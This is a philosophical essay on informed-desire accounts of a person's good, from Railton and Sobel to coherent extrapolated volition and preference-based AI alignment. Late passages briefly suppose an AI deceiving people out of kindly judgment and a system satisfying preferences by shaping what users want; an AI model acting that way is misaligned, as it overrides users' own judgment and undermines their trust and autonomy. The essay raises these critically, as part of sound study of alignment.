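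I think Shemmer's limit is too strict. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want *or seek*, so A+ needn't wish for a sudden change in A's desires. He can want A to try a spoonful of vanilla, and the liking would then arise in the ordinary way, much as Lonnie's liking for clear liquids did. People can also reasonably follow recommendations that nobody can prove to them. If a friend has been right about the last twenty films, A has good reason to trust her about the next one without her showing that it serves a goal he already has. And Railton's definition concerns what A+ *would* want for A, so nobody has to deliver the advice or persuade A to follow it.

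The question about A+'s motives is harder to answer. *Moral Realism* partly answers it by having A+ imagine himself in A's place, where he would have to live with his own advice. Chappell, in *Ideal Decisions*, makes this more vivid by supposing that A+ will turn back into A as soon as he has decided. A commenter there pointed out that A+ might still despise A, as a person on medication may feel disgust at what he does without it. A+ could then deliberately choose badly for A. Railton has to assume that most people's informed selves would not do this, which is another prediction about human psychology.

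### David and the music festival

Zhuang directs his objection at intrinsic interests. In his example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is intrinsically good for David, so that David-Plus would want him to go. Zhuang asks how anybody else could know this about David-Plus, and he thinks every answer is bad for Railton.

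If outsiders can't know what is good for David, Zhuang says, then his good rests on an unexplained personal desire and the account risks being circular. If they know it because David is already a music fan, his good depends on his state of mind. This answer also fails for people who have never heard music but would love it. If they know it only because David *would* become a fan if fully informed, Zhuang sees no reason for the actual David to go, since he may feel nothing for music now.

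The charge of circularity seems to rest on a confusion between what is true of David and what other people can find out. The uranium has its chance of decaying whether or not anyone has studied it, and David may be disposed to love music even if nobody can tell. As for independence, Railton means that a person's good doesn't depend on anyone's *opinion* of what it is, though it can still depend on that person's mind. In the same way, David's weight depends on his past choices about food, but he can't lower it by believing that he is thin.

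Zhuang's last point is stronger. Railton can answer part of it, because David-Plus must consider David's present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. If David would be bored all evening, David-Plus has no obvious reason to send him. But suppose David would come to love the music, believes this, and still doesn't care. He is in the same position as the monk who can predict what a year in the city would make him want. Railton can say the festival would be good for David, but he can't guarantee that this will matter to David.

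Zhuang adds that Lonnie's case seems easy only because nearly everyone shares his interest in health. Railton would agree that people judge each other's interests partly by similarity, since he expects people with similar reduction bases to have similar interests. But this means the definition itself gives no method for finding out what is intrinsically good for someone unusual.

### The order in which A becomes A+

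In note 19 of *Moral Realism*, Railton wonders whether his description of A+, together with the psychology of desire, is definite enough to settle what A+ would want. He notes that people can often say how one new belief would change a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change of belief can consist of many such small ones, so the small changes might support "an extrapolation all the way to A+". This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

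Suppose, to use our own numbers, that A craves a rich stew with a strength of 8 and wants plain rice with a strength of 2. Learning how the cook makes the stew halves the craving, and learning what the stew will do to his stomach takes 3 points off. If he learns about the cook first, the craving falls from 8 to 4 and then to 1, so he ends up preferring the rice. If he learns about his stomach first, it falls from 8 to 5 and then to 2.5, so he still prefers the stew. He has the same information either way. If A+ would want A to have whichever meal A+ ends up preferring, then A's good depends on the order in which A+ learned the two facts.

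The gap is 1.5 however strong the craving was at the start, provided that neither result falls below zero. Halving a craving of strength *c* and then subtracting 3 leaves *c*/2 − 3, while subtracting 3 and then halving leaves *c*/2 − 1.5. If both facts subtracted points, or if both halved the craving, the order would not matter. Nobody knows how facts combine in people's minds, and ten facts can come in more than 3.6 million orders.

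Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which would make several options equally good for A. That doesn't help here, because each version of A+ has a definite preference, one for the rice and the other for the stew. Railton would do better to say that an option is best for A only if A+ would favor it whatever the order of learning. Clear liquids would probably pass this test for Lonnie, since the facts all favor them. The choice between stew and rice is closer, and there would be no fact about which is better for A. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's 1994 paper by the blogger Gwern, recommends something similar for cases where informed selves disagree.

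Railton also suggests a way around the problem. People with very different desires also tend to have different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. So if A+'s beliefs are completely fixed, his desires may be largely fixed too. A general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together could make A+ unnecessary, because we could use it to predict A's objectified interests directly from the facts about A.

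However, the correlation may have other causes. Two sisters may share both beliefs and desires because they grew up in the same house, and people often believe what they want to believe. Railton also says that A+'s beliefs are fixed only "given a choice of language", so Velleman's objection to Brandt may apply here too. A+ may respond differently to a fact, such as the professor's commute, depending on how he describes it to himself.

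### From one person's good to everyone's

Railton needs reasonably definite interests because he builds his account of moral rightness out of them. Brandt asked which moral code fully rational people would support for their society, whereas Railton asks what would be rational, given full and vivid information, from a social point of view that counts the interests of everyone potentially affected equally. Because the information is full and vivid, these are objective interests. On this account, an act is right to the degree that it approximates what would best achieve everyone's intrinsic non-moral good, taken together. So a person sometimes ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of his own objective interests.

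Railton describes a rough social counterpart to Lonnie's learning. A society that discounts the interests of some group risks unrest, which pressures it to take that group into account. He doesn't think this guarantees moral progress, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

Counting interests equally requires some way of comparing them. Railton has a fully informed person ask whether she would care more about having one interest satisfied if she were person A or another satisfied if she were person B. He assumes that the answers would be fairly definite and much the same from person to person. He doesn't assume that all interests consist in a single good such as happiness, which is one reason his theory differs from classical utilitarianism.

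This seems safe enough when a shop has one bottle of water left and must choose between Lonnie and a healthy customer who merely likes the brand. It seems much less safe when a town can afford either a chapel for the monk or a concert hall for David, because whoever compares them must imagine caring about prayer as the monk does and about music as David would. Railton observes that people rely on a similar but somewhat weaker kind of comparison in their own lives when they choose between futures in which they would want different things.

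## Comparing whole lives, and extrapolating a person's wants for an AI system

Choosing between futures in which one would want different things is also the hardest task for a fully informed self. Suppose the monk is deciding whether to stay in the monastery for good or leave for the city. He can look up the rents and the hours of prayer, but he also needs to know what each life would be like for him, and he may be able to learn that only by living it. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a more fanciful example in *Becoming a Vampire*. Nobody can know what being a vampire is like without being one, so someone offered the chance to become one can't compare that life with her present one.

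Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach "unworkable", partly because living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Even an advisor with enough time to live every life in turn could face this problem. If he enters a monastery after forty years in the city, he may find the silence unbearable, but he learns little from this about how it would feel to someone who had never left the monastery.

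### Sobel's four objections

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2012) discusses four objections from Sobel's paper. One is that people's outlooks change over time, so a person has many possible informed selves, who may disagree. In our example, the monk's informed self at thirty might score the two lives differently than his informed self at sixty.

| | Monastery | City |
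|---|---|---|
| Informed self at thirty | 10 | 4 |
| Informed self at sixty | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |
| Total with the later self's scores doubled | 16 | 20 |

The monastery wins by a point only because of the scale the later self happens to use. If he doubled all his scores, he would still make the same choice, but the city would win, as it would with any multiplier above 1.2. If each self instead gives 1 to the life he prefers and 0 to the other, the two lives tie. Trusting only one of the selves would avoid having to combine their scores, but it is hard to say why the monk at sixty should overrule the monk at thirty.

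In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist argues that a person's feelings about a life count only if he has them while leading it. This leaves fewer viewpoints to weigh, and it seems right about the city man's horror of silence. But suppose the monk, while living in each place, would give the monastery a 10 and the city an 8. These scores still come from two men with different outlooks, and doubling the scale behind the city score would again reverse the result.

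Sobel also objects to what he considers the most plausible way for an advisor to experience many lives. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next with a fresh mind, and gets all his memories back at the end. Sobel doubts that the advisor could then weigh the lives fairly. If he suddenly remembers both forty years of prayer and forty years of dinner parties, he has to judge them from some outlook, which may be very different from the one he had while living either life.

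He might also go mad. A definition can require him to stay sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the monk to speak for him could stay sane through all this. The worry about memory is more serious, because it would apply even to a mind that could bear any number of lives.

Sobel's last objection is that an advisor who has known a far better existence may decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Sobel doesn't deny that death is sometimes best for a person, but he worries that the advisor may be reacting to the contrast, as people do when they imagine living with severe mental damage after an accident. Such a life can look terrible compared with the present one and still be worth living.

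### Rosati on the advisor's point of view

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of such an advisor may not be coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. A person's tastes stay the same when she picks peach over licorice, but choosing between these lives means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

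Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's account as it stands, since full information would require the advisor to occupy conflicting points of view at once. Norlin is less convinced. He says Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems, and he points out that she might accept an account on which a person knows everything she is *capable* of knowing. This is a reasonable fallback, but it faces Loeb's problem, because the monk's good would then not depend on anything about the city that he is incapable of appreciating.

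Rosati's other objection is that the advisor may lack authority over the actual person. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must empathize with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because a chocolate-obsessed version of them would. Shemmer reports that Rosati is unsure how far this argument goes. Rosati allows that the advisor can have authority as long as her standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person want a wider view.

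Rosati also thinks full-information accounts deal poorly with the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, and her ideals may conflict with those. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to her advisor.

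Beaulieu adds that the changes a person undergoes in becoming fully informed are beneficial, which is harder to defend. If "beneficial" means good for her, he relies on the notion that the account is supposed to define, the same difficulty Shemmer found in calling A+ benevolent. If it means only that she would approve of the changes, a woman who is content with her bluntness still has no reason to listen.

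### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goals people should give a machine much more intelligent than themselves. His answer, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was that the machine should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished we were, and "had grown up farther together". It should do this where these extrapolated wishes agree. Nick Tarleton explained in 2010 that the machine would extrapolate once and then act on the result, which might be a set of goals that people would be willing to give to a superintelligence.

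Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that finding humanity's extrapolated wants may require finding, at least in part, the extrapolated wants of each individual, which they call personal CEV. They document the close resemblance between personal CEV and accounts like Railton's. Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky all correct a person's beliefs while building on motives the person already has. This resemblance alone doesn't show that Yudkowsky took the idea from Brandt or Railton.

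The main difference is that Brandt and Railton use the corrected wants to define a person's good, whereas personal CEV is supposed to help a machine find it. Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, but a method only has to be accurate enough. They would accept a method that led to what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live".

This does make the machine's task easier, because a measurement can be useful without being exact, while a definition has to be right. A thermometer that is off by half a degree is still useful. But people can check a thermometer against other ways of measuring temperature. If the only standard for the machine's answer is what the person would want when fully informed, nobody can say how accurate the method is without facing Sobel's objections again. Tolerance for error is also less reassuring when a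 superintelligence will extrapolate once and act on the result.

They also distinguish idealizing people from extrapolating them. An idealized person simply has traits such as knowing everything, while an extrapolated person is what somebody would become through a particular series of changes. CEV extrapolates, so its procedure includes the order in which people learn things, which Railton worried about in a note.

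### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson find that all four of Sobel's objections seem to threaten personal CEV too. They then consider a model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in his life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote on decisions and trade with one another.

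This gives the disagreeing selves a way to reach a decision. No member has to live several lives and recover the memories, so the two objections about amnesia don't arise. But Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the members may still look down on the ordinary person and vote for his death. No member will have lived every life, so each may misjudge some of them. If most of the paths lead to madness, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". And if the simulations are detailed enough, people may have obligations to the members themselves.

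The parliament settles the first objection less fully than they suggest. With one vote each, the monk's selves at thirty and sixty are tied. If three members come from paths that stay in the monastery and two from paths that leave, the monastery will probably win. The result now depends on which selves get seats instead of on the scale. Trading would help if there were several decisions, since the city selves might give way on where to live in return for a say in how much to travel. A reader of the article asked why a parliament should be acceptable for comparing well-being within one person when people don't accept it as the final way to compare well-being between persons.

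Muehlhauser and Williamson say that the parliament may be inadequate as a definition of value but is more plausible as a source of evidence. However, Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* includes voting and negotiation between representatives of different perspectives among the procedures that could define what is valuable for someone. Anyone who used the parliament to define value would need a principled answer to the question about seats.

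### Bleach, heroin and Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Muehlhauser and Williamson's article that CEV has to be something a programmer could, at least in principle, compute. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but if it is told which positions count as a win, it can search for moves that lead to one, even if it can't search far enough to play perfectly.

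Yudkowsky's example of how CEV might start is a man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A machine with an accurate model of the man would predict that he drinks it. Yudkowsky proposes separating the man's values from his beliefs, replacing his beliefs with the machine's more accurate ones, and running the decision again. The man values water and the corrected belief is that the glass contains bleach, so the new decision is to leave the glass alone.

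So far this corrects only the man's choice of means, a correction even Hubin would allow. Yudkowsky goes further by modelling the man as thinking for longer, knowing more about himself and perhaps choosing how to modify himself. These steps could change what the man wants for its own sake, as Brandt and Railton allow. Yudkowsky admits that getting consistent values out of an accurate but messy model of human decisions is not simple.

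He also doubts that the right judgment of a life is always the one a person would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want a machine to treat that as a reason to give it to him now. He would rather have his possible future experiences judged by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have.

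This handles heroin better than Brandt's test handles the alcoholic's craving. Its implications are less clear for David, who would come to love music but doesn't care about it now. If David cares generally about future enjoyment, his current values can support the festival and still rule out heroin. If he doesn't, they may rule out both. Yudkowsky recognizes that he has moved Sobel's problem into the construction of the extrapolated self rather than solved it.

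Yudkowsky suspects that the advisor who recommends death is making a familiar human mistake. People typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, or a little more, and the advisor sees the ordinary life as a huge loss. But loss aversion can't be the whole explanation. Suppose, to use our own numbers, that death counts as 0, the monk's life as 55 and the advisor's as 100. Doubling every loss raises the drop to the monk's life from 45 to 90, but it also raises the drop to death from 100 to 200. The advisor would prefer death only if he treated the monk's life as a loss and death as neutral. Yudkowsky's remedy works in either case. The extrapolated self should evaluate outcomes instead of gains and losses, and have an accurate model of how the actual person would experience them.

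### Extrapolating people separately or together

Tarleton also described a plan in which a machine would first correct each person's preferences separately, through facts and reflection. The extrapolated people would then negotiate the superintelligence's goals. Under Yudkowsky's formula, by contrast, people "had grown up farther together", so they influence one another while their wants are still changing.

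If the monk and David develop together, David may come to see the value of a chapel before anyone has to choose between it and a concert hall. Under Tarleton's plan, each develops separately and then they bargain, which protects the monk from being talked out of his faith by a more persuasive majority. But the plan needs a final answer about what each individual would want, so Sobel's objections apply to it directly. Bargains also tend to favor whoever would lose least by walking away, whereas Railton's social point of view counts everyone's interests equally.

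### Whether informed preferences are the right target for AI

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the system to produce the kind people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined or described values. The researchers drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works on training language models and learning from human feedback, which probably raised the 82% figure.

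These preferences differ considerably from anyone's informed wants. They come from the people who rate the answers, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that they stay fixed after data collection even as users change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects more generally to treating preferences as basic. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and a ranking leaves those reasons out.

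One response is to correct the preferences. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of people whose choices go in a circle. Somebody might choose Lisbon over Rome, Rome over Oslo, and Oslo over Lisbon, yet agree on reflection that preferences shouldn't work that way. A system that copied these choices would copy an oversight instead of serving the person's actual interests. This is a good reason not to imitate people exactly, but consistency requires only that one of the three preferences change and doesn't determine which.

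Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that anyone who corrects preferences needs standards from outside those preferences. They ask, "What counts as 'full information'?" and think the question can't be answered from preferences alone. Velleman's objection to Brandt supports them, since even a complete set of facts can move a person differently depending on how he pictures it. They propose "thick models of value" that would represent why people care about things and distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fads. With such a model, an assistant might recognize that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

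Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is mostly theoretical, and it still relies partly on informed preferences. To tell a real change of values from manipulation, they ask whether the person would endorse the change after reflection and further deliberation. This is close to the test that Brandt and Railton were trying to make precise, and it raises the same question of which version of the person must endorse the change.

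The question is more pressing for AI than it was for Brandt's gambler, because an AI system can change the wants it is supposed to serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction helps create preferences, so a system that only has to satisfy them could succeed by shaping what people want. Asking people afterwards whether they approve is not enough of a safeguard, because the heroin addict also approves.

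Other proposals also look beyond people's present wants but limit what extrapolation may decide. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals needs them. A machine following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would endorse some kindly deception, but the floor would forbid this. Railton could accept the floor even if a person's informed self would want their actual self never to learn a family secret, since a rule about what machines may do doesn't have to define what is good for anyone. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is also more cautious than CEV and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint.

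Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the target altogether. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Suppose Lonnie asks such an assistant where to buy milk. A good assistant would probably tell him that he seems dehydrated and that water would help, then give him directions to the milk if he still wanted it. The standards of its role determine how far the assistant may override him. But the assistant also has to know that water would be better for Lonnie than milk, and those standards don't explain why it would be.
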